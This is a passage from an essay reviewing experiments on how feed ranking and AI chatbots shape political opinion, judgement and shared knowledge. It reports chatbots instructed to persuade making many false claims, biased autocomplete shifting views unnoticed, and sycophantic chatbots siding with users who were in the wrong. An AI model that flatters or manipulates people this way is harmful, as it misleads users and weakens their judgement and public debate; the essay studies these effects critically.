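This feed showed people less toxic content and less outrage than the engagement-based feed did. It also moved their estimates of how others viewed toxic posts about three points back towards the estimates of people on the chronological feed, although after the election this difference fell just short of statistical significance. It didn't significantly change how much political or toxic content people thought there was. After the election, its users reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did.

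Brady takes this as a sign that platforms could reduce divisive content without losing users. But the participants had agreed to log in twice a day, so they were unlikely to leave even if they found the feed duller. Although the finding on enjoyment is encouraging, it doesn't show whether people would come back without being paid.

The alternative feed showed slightly less constructive content than the engagement-based feed, even though the researchers had built it to promote such content. About a tenth of the posts that the classifier rated as constructive also expressed moral outrage, typically by giving a reasoned argument and then condemning somebody, and the engagement-based feed tended to promote those posts. Very frequent posters also wrote more constructive posts than other people, as well as more toxic ones, so showing fewer of their posts may reduce both kinds.

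The feed's formula penalises toxicity and rewards constructiveness, which seems to conflict with Brady's statement to Kellogg Insight that the feed makes no "top-down decision about content itself" and only evens out the influence of different users. In an early test, the toxicity classifier flagged a delighted post, full of swearing, about an improvement to a graphics program. The finished feed would not have penalised that post because it wasn't political, but it might penalise a post by a resident who swore with joy at the library's rescue. The referees also objected to the feed's original name, "representative diversification", because its posts weren't really representative. The feed may well be an improvement, but it replaces one set of judgements about what people should see with another.

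### From individual users to a whole public

All these experiments took place in the United States, mostly around elections, and lasted between seven weeks and three months. The participants were volunteers who already used the platforms. Bluesky's users lean left, and the researchers studying X admitted only people who used it at least several times a month. Companies often change their algorithms, so X may no longer have the effects it had in 2023.

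These experiments also compare individuals who live in the same public, while the claim about the common good concerns the public itself. Running them everywhere for years would not solve this problem. Suppose candidates for the council learn from ranked feeds that insults get attention. Residents with chronological feeds will hear the same insults at public meetings as residents with ranked feeds. An experiment comparing the two groups would find no difference, even though ranking had changed the whole campaign.

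The direct effect on public opinion could also be smaller than the effects on individual users suggest. About 21% of American adults use X, according to a Pew Research Center figure that the philosopher Belén Laspra cites for Science Media Centre Spain. Even if the algorithm had shifted every one of these users by 0.12 SD, the average for all adults would shift by only about 0.025 SD. But Laspra adds that journalists and politicians are heavily represented on X and bring what they find there into news coverage and parliamentary debate. A change in what a few thousand of them consider important could reach people who don't use X, and experiments on ordinary users would not detect that.

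Researchers can study whole populations by comparing places that adopt a technology at different times. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021) did this for mobile internet across more than a hundred countries, and found that approval of governments fell as coverage spread, except where the state censored the internet. This method captures the effects of a whole community changing at once. But it can't separate the effects of feed ranking from those of everything else people do on their phones, and some of those governments may have deserved the lower ratings.

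## What experiments on chatbots show about political beliefs

A chatbot can reply to a person's objections, so it might change minds in ways that a social media feed can't. Researchers have tested this in two situations that are easy to confuse. In some experiments, they instruct a chatbot to persuade people, as a political campaign might. In others, people ask a chatbot about politics and it answers as it usually does. A chatbot that could persuade a resident to support closing the library when instructed to do so won't necessarily affect her views when she only asks what the library costs.

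### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports three large experiments of the first kind. They tested 19 LLMs on 707 political issues with adults in the UK. Early versions of the paper describe 76,977 participants, but that number counts responses, so fewer people took part.

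Each participant rated their agreement with statements about an issue on a scale from 0 to 100. An LLM then argued for a position the researchers had chosen in advance, using one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or presenting evidence. Afterwards the participant rated the statements again, and the researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no such conversation. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

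The average shift was 9.4 points. A resident who started at 40 on support for the council closing the library would end up at about 49, still slightly against. Talking with the model GPT-4o moved people about 9 points, compared with 6.1 for reading a 200-word message it wrote. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained, or roughly three to four points.

The advantage of conversation over text is less certain than those figures suggest. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Their studies were smaller, so they could have missed a three-point difference. Americans may also have firmer opinions on their most controversial issues than British people have on many of the 707 issues.

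Hackenburg and colleagues also compared several ways of making an LLM more persuasive:

| Change | Extra persuasion (points) | Effect without the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size as the old one | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Picking each reply with a second model trained to predict which reply would persuade most (open models) | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Telling the LLM to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be as persuasive as it could | 2.3 | 8.3 |
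| Training with ten times as much computing power (projected) | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Giving the LLM information about the person | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Post-training and instructions therefore mattered more than size, and personalisation mattered least. That should reduce the fear that chatbots will persuade people by exploiting personal information. But the LLMs were given only a person's starting opinion, their reasons for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. The experiments didn't test chatbots with far more information, such as a year of someone's conversations.

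Using a second model to pick replies raised the persuasive effect of one small open model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Many small models can run on a laptop, so a campaign could build a persuasive chatbot without a large AI company's cooperation.

All these models date from May 2025 or earlier. Hackenburg and colleagues expected that AI could become more persuasive than even elite human persuaders, because it can produce so much information so quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports in its title that this has happened, at least in writing.

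### More claims, and more false ones

The LLMs were most persuasive when they made many claims that someone could check. Each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion. The researchers had randomly assigned the strategies but not the number of claims, so this doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. Still, some strategies that psychologists favour, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, worked less well than simply telling the LLM to be persuasive.

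The evidence became less accurate as the LLMs became more persuasive, so even though people seem to have responded to evidence, this may not be good news for public argument. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, found 81% of the claims accurate overall. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

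Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive settings. An LLM with those settings would move people 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at the start 26.5 points. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which almost 30%, or six or seven, would be false or misleading. An average conversation contained about one such claim.

False claims didn't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one LLM to make things up, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. A more likely explanation is that an LLM runs short of true facts when it has to produce many supporting ones. The resident can't easily tell which claims are true. If a chatbot gives her 22 reasons to close the library, she is unlikely to check them all, and a neighbour with three good reasons to keep it may seem badly informed.

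Williams's commercial argument for accurate chatbots is about companies that sell answers to their users, so it doesn't apply well to a chatbot that serves a political campaign.

### Three elections

Opinions about a policy may be easier to move than opinions about a candidate. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments conducted during the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election and the 2025 Polish presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned people to chat with an LLM that supported one of the leading candidates, and asked about their preferences before and after. Another experiment was about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs.

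More than 2,300 Americans took part in an experiment about two months before their election. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, reports that the other American shifts were mostly between two and three points. In Canada, where about 1,500 people took part, the effect was around ten points. One plausible reason for the smaller American shifts is that nearly every American had already spent years forming an opinion of Donald Trump.

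About a third of the American effect, roughly one point, remained more than a month later. Points on this scale measure preference for a candidate, not percentages of votes. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 will almost certainly still vote the same way, though shifts among a few people near the middle could matter in a close election.

These chatbots also relied mainly on facts and evidence. Although the researchers had told every chatbot to be truthful, those supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Vargiu and Nai, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), conclude that AI persuasion can exploit "imbalances in what the models ‘know’". If so, supporters of different parties could use the same product in good faith and still add different amounts of false information to the debate.

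The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which might have made them more guarded. Because they were in a study, they also gave the chatbot more attention than most people give to politics. Hackenburg and colleagues call getting this attention the critical bottleneck for AI persuasion. It is unclear how many people would choose to have a long, demanding argument about politics with a machine when nobody is paying them. A campaign can put a chatbot on its website, but the likely visitors are people who already support it. So these results are better evidence of how chatbots could affect a willing listener than of how they will affect an electorate.

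### What people ask in ordinary use

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines real political conversations with chatbots and finds that, unlike in those experiments, people mainly want practical help. They bring up taxes, courts, public services and wars, and often need to deal with an institution or a document. Looking for information, writing and working on documents make up 89.5% of what users send in these conversations. A resident is therefore more likely to ask a chatbot to explain a letter from the council than to debate the council's duties.

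Some people use chatbots to help them decide how to vote. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 people in the four days after the British election of July 2024. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had used one for political information relevant to their choice, which amounts to up to 13% of all eligible voters. A separate question about sources of political information over the previous four weeks gave a lower figure of 9%, compared with 54% for television. Both figures are more than two years old, and chatbots have gained many users since.

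Among those who used chatbots this way, 87% found them accurate. That is weak evidence of accuracy, since people usually ask a question because they don't know the answer. So the researchers, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, also tested what people learned.

Researchers asked 1,147 people how strongly they believed various true and false claims about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid policy. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either an internet search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude or a model from the French company Mistral), and rated all the claims again. The researchers used the ratings on the other two topics to estimate how much people's answers would have changed anyway.

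After doing research, people believed the true claims more and the false ones less, and they improved by nearly the same amount with chatbots as with search. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for search users. The pattern held for all three families of models, which matters because one of the researchers works for Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

The data are compatible with chatbots improving people's beliefs by anywhere from about a third less to about half more than search did, so the experiment doesn't establish that the two are equally good. Many search engines also now put an AI summary above their results, so the comparison is partly with a kind of search that people are using less. But the experiment is evidence against the common fear that asking a chatbot about politics leaves people misinformed.

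Researching a topic also made people's own opinions more progressive, again by about the same amount with search as with chatbots. Anyone who objects to chatbots because people move left after using them would have to object to search too.

### Why a slanted chatbot might seem harmless

The same team then gave GPT-4o special instructions and tested it on another 1,711 people. One version had to support whatever the user already believed, and another had to argue for a randomly chosen position. Neither changed people's beliefs more than ordinary GPT-4o did. This is surprising because Hackenburg, a lead author of both papers, found large effects elsewhere.

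Averaging the results may explain the difference. Suppose the chatbot persuades one resident to believe a true claim more strongly and her neighbour to believe it less strongly by the same amount. Their average belief stays the same, even though both have changed their minds. Because the persuasive version argued in random directions, its effects could have cancelled out. The effects of flattery could also cancel out if it made believers more certain and doubters more doubtful.

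The measure of extremism wouldn't have caught this either, because Luettgau and colleagues counted a change only when someone crossed the midpoint between the progressive and conservative sides of the scale. They wouldn't have counted a person whose chatbot flattered her from mild agreement into complete certainty. The null result is therefore reassuring about average knowledge, but much less so about whether flattery pushes people apart.

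An experiment with consistently biased chatbots did find an effect. The University of Washington's *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* describes how Jillian Fisher, Katharina Reinecke and others gave each participant, either a Democrat or a Republican, a normal, liberal-biased or conservative-biased version of ChatGPT. In one task, people used the chatbot to learn about political topics they probably had no strong views on. They tended to move towards their chatbot's bias, even when it went against their party. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions* gives the example of Democrats who became more supportive of a conservative position after talking to the conservative version.

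Much of local politics consists of topics like these. A resident may have fixed views on abortion but none on how her town should fund its library. She is also less likely to have heard opposing arguments about library funding, so if the first explanation she reads is slanted, she has few others to weigh it against. Who might slant it deliberately depends on who controls the models.

### The slant in an ordinary summary

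A model can also produce politically slanted text without being asked to. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans short summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some people read Wikipedia's summaries, and others read summaries GPT-4o wrote either in its default style or with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

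The readers then answered questions about related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), these were the results:

| Summary | Average opinion afterwards | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 SD more liberal |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 SD more liberal |
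| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | 0.13 SD more conservative |

The default summaries moved opinion about as much as seven weeks of X's algorithm did, though in the opposite direction. But the readers answered right after reading, and the questions were closely tied to the events. Both of these would make the effect look larger than it might be a month later.

When Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect on any group, and a further analysis found moderate evidence that there was no effect. But the liberal framing changed opinions in all three groups. So there is good evidence that framing can change opinions, but the evidence that GPT-4o's default framing does so is weaker than the headline result suggests.

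Wikipedia isn't a neutral standard either, so a summary to the left of Wikipedia's could be closer to a fair account of the strike or further from one. Still, a fact-checker would have passed every summary in the experiment. Two neighbours could read accurate histories of their library, one about the workers who campaigned for it and the other about its cost to taxpayers, and come to the same meeting with different ideas of what the town owes to whom.

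### Moving people towards the centre

Chatbots that all leaned the same way would at least give people similar accounts of events. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (2026), Burn-Murdoch tested which political views the main chatbots lead people toward, using 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. Each chatbot discussed each topic several times with simulated users who held different political views.

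All the chatbots steered users away from the most extreme positions, but in slightly different directions. Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left* reports that OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled users towards the centre-left, and Grok towards the centre-right. Burn-Murdoch found that this held on average even when a chatbot knew the user's politics and might simply have agreed with them.

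The simulated users were LLMs, as UnHerd (2026) points out, so the test can show what chatbots tend to say to people with different views, but not whether those people would believe it. An LLM playing a hardliner won't end the conversation in anger or ask a friend who thinks the chatbot is biased. It may also yield to a reasonable argument more readily than the person it imitates, because companies train LLMs to be agreeable.

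Suppose real people responded as the simulated ones did. In a made-up example, political views run from 0 on the far left to 100 on the far right, and a chatbot moves everyone a tenth of the way towards 40. A resident at 0 moves to 4, one at 50 moves to 49, and one at 100 moves to 94. The town is less polarised, because the distance between the extremes has shrunk from 100 to 90. But the chatbot has also moved the moderate resident to the left, and it has moved the resident on the far right further than the one on the far left.

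If a second chatbot draws people towards 60, two neighbours who both start at 50 and use different chatbots will finish at 49 and 51. Each chatbot makes its own users more alike, but the two neighbours agree slightly less than before.

Optimists can reasonably prefer this to what feeds may do. But moving someone from an extreme view to a moderate one still changes what she thinks, and it isn't neutral just because the new view is nearer the middle. A radical and a conservative could also both become more moderate about library spending without caring any more about each other's children.

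### Chatbots that argue and listen

Some researchers have built chatbots to reduce polarisation. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, had 1,035 American adults chat with a version of GPT-4o-mini. The participants knew they were talking to an AI. It argued against each person's most polarised political view, on subjects such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine. One version was firm and direct, while another acknowledged the person's view, hedged its own claims and asked questions. A control group had a pleasant chat about something other than politics.

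People held less extreme views after either kind of argument than after the pleasant chat. With the chatbot that listened, they also felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them, were more prepared to admit the limits of their knowledge, and said they were more willing to talk with opponents, human or AI. The increased warmth suggests that a good conversation with a machine can improve how people feel about other citizens.

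Participants' statements about future conversations were only intentions, and the experiments measured them just after a friendly exchange. The experiments also differed from ordinary chatbot use, because chatbots often agree with their users and this one had instructions to oppose them. For people to use such a chatbot outside an experiment, a company would have to offer one and people would have to want it.

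Reducing polarisation may not always require a conversation. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (2025) compared AI conversations with paid human persuaders and a fixed text. On immigration and the war in Ukraine, all three reduced polarisation by roughly ten percentage points, with no significant difference between them, although people enjoyed the AI conversations more. These findings and Hruschka and Appel's are consistent if arguments change opinions in almost any form, while feeling heard changes how people regard their opponents.

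Hruschka and Appel don't think less polarisation is always better. They note that polarisation can rise because a marginalised group is demanding equal power, and that compromise with a position that denies people equal rights isn't a reasonable goal. They limited their experiments to disagreements they thought a democracy could usefully discuss. Anyone who used such a chatbot outside a laboratory would also have to decide which disagreements to include, and some of the people it tried to moderate would object to that decision.

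*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people believed it was politically biased. In the experiment, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics by arguing for the view that most academic economists hold. If conservatives come to see the leading chatbots as liberal, and liberals come to see Grok as conservative, each group may dismiss what the other has learned from its chatbot, even when it is true.

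## Whether reliance on AI narrows thought and weakens judgement

A chatbot can affect how a resident thinks even if it leaves her opinions unchanged. If she and her neighbours get their ideas from similar models, they may have fewer ideas between them. If she accepts answers without checking them, she may lose practice at working things out, as the argument from practical judgement predicts. And a chatbot that flatters her may make her harder to get along with. Researchers have tested all three claims, but they have tested judgement mostly on puzzles and sums, which differ greatly from deciding what a town owes its members.

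### Similar answers from different models

Homogenisation is the narrowing of differences between what people write or think, and it can happen even while everyone's work improves. Suppose six residents write to the council to defend the library, and each gives the one reason that matters most to her. All six reasons are different, and they include the warm room in January, the large-print shelf and the help with job applications. If the residents instead ask a chatbot for help, and each gets the same three well-argued points about literacy, internet access and community, every letter reads better and contains three reasons instead of one. But nobody mentions the warm room, and the council hears three reasons in total instead of six.

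In 2024, Doshi and Hauser reported a similar result for short stories. Readers rated stories as more creative when the writers had received ideas from an LLM, but those stories also resembled each other more.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that the models repeat themselves. The researchers collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots. They then used software to score how close the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe iPhone cases, models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

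A re-analysis by Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, makes those scores look less dramatic. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are only 0.1 to 0.2. But any two letters about a library will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. The original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains. Neither team collected answers from people, who may also repeat themselves a good deal.

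The study's best-known example holds up only in part. Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time and reported that the answers fell into two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. With 15 newer models, Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 80.5% of answers but a weaver in only 13.6%, fewer than had a sculptor or a pickpocket. There was one dominant idea and many rare ones, with no second main group. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. A resident who tells the chatbot about her own winters in the reading room will probably get a more distinctive letter than one who types a single line, though the single line is easier to write.

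### Suggestions in the middle of a sentence

Writing assistants can also influence the opinions people express in writing. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People given an assistant biased towards one answer were twice as likely as those writing alone to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

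*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), which *Science Advances* published in March 2026, extended this to 2,582 people in two experiments. The issues included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. As before, the researchers made the assistant favour one side, and people's opinions moved towards that side.

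Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that the shift was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. That is an eighth of the scale, or slightly more than the average shift Hackenburg and colleagues got from whole conversations with chatbots instructed to persuade. The comparison is rough because the issues and questions differed. But people in a persuasive conversation can at least see that the chatbot is arguing with them, whereas most of these participants didn't notice the autocomplete's bias.

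Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift in their attitudes. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that suggestions shifted attitudes more than ready-made arguments did, and attributes this to users in effect writing the biased view themselves. That can't be the whole explanation if, as Particle.news reports, attitudes also shifted among people who hadn't accepted the suggested text. Perhaps reading a suggestion while still deciding what to say is enough to shift them.

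These assistants were biased on purpose, so the experiments don't show how much an ordinary one shifts people's views. The effect also wouldn't always make people think more alike, since assistants with opposite slants would make their users' views diverge. Either way, the council would read each letter as independent evidence of what a resident thinks.

### Accepting the answer

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues that AI can diminish citizens' epistemic agency, meaning their control over how they form and revise their beliefs. It might do so, for example, by undermining their trust in their own ability to know things. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied a closely related habit they call "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with hardly any scrutiny.

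The researchers gave 1,372 people reasoning questions, many of them adapted from a test in which the obvious answer is wrong. In a classic question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with access to a chatbot could ignore it. Hidden instructions made it answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

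PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that in the first experiment, people working alone got about 46% of the questions right. Those with access to a chatbot consulted it on more than half of the questions. They got 71% right when it was correct and about 31% when it was wrong. Once they had opened the chat, they followed wrong advice about 80% of the time. Having the chatbot also made people more confident, even when its advice was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback didn't remove the pattern.

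Surrender can still be a sensible policy. By these figures, access to the chatbot raises a person's score by 25 points when it is right and lowers it by 15 when it is wrong, so it improves the average score as long as the chatbot is right more than three times in eight. Current models do far better than that on such puzzles. Surrender is riskier where nobody can check the answer, and it may also make people less willing to admit what they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this happens even when the advice is wrong and people have a reason to be accurate.

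### What remains when the AI is gone

Shaw and Nave measured how people perform with access to a chatbot. Someone who does badly with a faulty chatbot may still reason as well as ever without one. To find out whether people's own ability has changed, researchers have to take the AI away. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) did this in experiments with 1,222 people, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*.

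In the first experiment, people solved twelve fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar and the control group didn't. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning and everyone got three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these, against 74% in the control group. But the researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. This removed weak participants from the control group, while AI answers kept similar people in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with a short test beforehand, and the gap shrank to six percentage points.

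| Group in the second experiment | Solved without AI | Skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Control group, never had AI | 77% | 7% |
| Everyone who had access to AI | 71% | 10% |
| Those who mainly asked for answers (61% of the AI group) | 65% | 13% |
| Those who asked for hints or clarification (27%) | 76% | 5% |
| Those who said they didn't use it (12%) | 89% | 7% |

The difference in skipping between everyone with AI access and the control group wasn't statistically significant. People chose how to use the AI, so the last three rows don't prove that asking for answers caused the harm. Those who ignored the AI did better than the control group, so they were probably more motivated or more able, even though all the groups scored similarly on the easy test at the start.

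The control group had also practised on eleven problems while many of the others were copying answers. The result may therefore reflect missed practice rather than damage to existing skills. Missing practice is still bad for beginners, and the result fits the claim that people acquire a skill by using it. Evidence that experienced people lose skills is weaker. Shaw and Nave mention research on doctors who performed endoscopies with AI and then did worse without it, but Liu and colleagues class that evidence as correlational.

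Other experiments have found that AI can help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews one by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to an assistant raised 211 people's scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 SD. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. The same review reports that professional software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz, and that the losses were associated with delegating the work to AI.

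People at work may also use AI to attempt things they couldn't do before. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports that 36.9% of 331 Microsoft developers surveyed described taking on work that had been beyond their reach. These are the developers' own accounts, and people are poor judges of what they could do unaided. Still, it would be odd to call developers deskilled because they now do harder work with help.

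The evidence suggests that the effects of AI depend more on how people use it than on whether they use it. People seem to learn as much or more when they ask it for an explanation, but less when they ask for the answer. However, all these tests have right answers, and most lasted minutes or days. They don't show whether a resident who lets a chatbot weigh up the library's future becomes worse at judging such questions herself.

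### Asking for a verdict

The closest evidence on that comes from *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025, looking for ones that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values.

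They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into ranking economic needs above the environment. If she is short of time, she might have it draft a public comment that misstates her position.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rate of moderate or severe cases of any kind was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for society and culture, and below 1% for software development. The society and culture figure matters most here because questions about what people owe each other are most likely to fall in that category.

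In the cases involving value judgements, users nearly always asked for a verdict on whether they were wrong or what kind of person somebody was, and they seldom pushed back against the answer. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risks got more approval than average. They also became more common in that set between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers don't know why.

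These figures describe potential harm. The researchers found some users who regretted sending messages that Claude had written, but none who later recognised a moral judgement as not their own. They would have seen this only if the user had said so in the same conversation. Claude also did the classifying, and more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

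Sharma and colleagues sensibly treat a lost skill as a loss of power only when someone needs that skill to see her situation accurately and act on her values. Few people who navigate by GPS, for example, are worse off for being unable to steer by the stars. However, the researchers treat values as something each person must discover for herself. A resident could meet their standard, with clear beliefs and values entirely her own, and still take no interest in what happens to her neighbours.

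### Flattery and quarrels

If people approve of conversations like these, companies have a reason to provide them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much chatbots already flatter their users and how this affects people in a quarrel.

They first collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these posters had. Eleven leading models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a poster who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply reminded the poster of a duty to other park users, explaining that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable" and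 shifted the blame to the park, saying it was unfortunate that the park hadn't provided bins.

The effects of flattery on people don't depend on which model produces it, though the models in the study are no longer the newest and later ones may flatter less. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either an agreeable chatbot or a critical one. On a seven-point scale, those with the agreeable chatbot felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had used the critical chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had used the agreeable one. Yet people trusted the agreeable chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

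The experiments had no neutral group, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them sorry. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as agreement. When someone describes a real quarrel, nobody else knows who was right. A person whose family has for years bullied her into apologising may be better off with a chatbot that takes her side.

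The agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, which is the most worrying detail for public life. Judging in Arendt's sense depends on other people's standpoints, and a flattering reply omits the one the user most needs. Suppose the resident and the neighbour who prefers the youth club argue, and each asks a chatbot who was being unreasonable. If it sides with each of them, they will arrive at the next meeting more certain than before, without having heard each other's reasons. Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts rather than political ones, so this is an extrapolation, but a town that can't agree has to rely on people being willing to admit they went too far and keep talking.

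Flattery also works against homogenisation, since a chatbot that agrees with everybody will support different opinions for different users. Both could still happen, because people who ask an open question may get the same few ideas as everyone else, while people who reveal which side they are on may get support for it.

### A model of knowledge collapse

So far the evidence concerns individuals. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, ask what happens to a community's shared knowledge if everyone sensibly relies on good AI advice. Their mathematical model makes five main assumptions:

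1. A good decision takes general knowledge, which a community can share, as well as specific knowledge of one's own situation. Specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge.
2. Learning produces both. A resident who studies the council's budget to see how closing the library would affect her family also learns how the budget works, and some of that reaches her neighbours.
3. She decides how much effort to make by considering her own benefit, and ignores theirs.
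4. AI gives her advice about her own situation, which reduces her reason to study the budget. It adds nothing to general knowledge.
5. General knowledge goes out of date, so people have to keep renewing it.

These assumptions create a feedback loop. Better advice leads people to study less, which shrinks the community's general knowledge. What people learn about their own situation is then worth less to them, so they study even less.

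Let *X* be the stock of general knowledge, *A* the amount that people's learning adds in one period, and *S* the speed at which the world changes. The stock in the next period follows from this equation:

1 / *X*(next) = 1 / (*X* + *A*) + *S*

Suppose *X* is 4 and *S* is 0.05. If people add 1, the right-hand side is 1/5 + 0.05 = 0.25, and the stock stays at 4. If AI advice cuts what they add to 0.5, the right-hand side is 1/4.5 + 0.05, or about 0.272, and the stock falls to about 3.67. In the next period people add less than 0.5, because they now gain less from learning.

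Whether the decline stops depends on how strongly people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. Economists call this the elasticity of effort. With an elasticity of 2, a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by about 2%. In the model, the threshold is an elasticity of 4.

For example, if a community with very little general knowledge loses half of it, maintaining the rest takes only a quarter as much effort as before. With an elasticity of 2, people's effort falls to half, which is still more than enough, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, so knowledge keeps shrinking towards zero.

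Below an elasticity of 4, more accurate AI reduces the stock of shared knowledge, but some of it survives. Above 4, a community that starts with too little shared knowledge loses all of it, and once the AI's accuracy passes a certain threshold, even a community that starts with a great deal loses it all. Better AI can leave people worse off, because excellent advice about their own situation is useless to them without the general knowledge to apply it.

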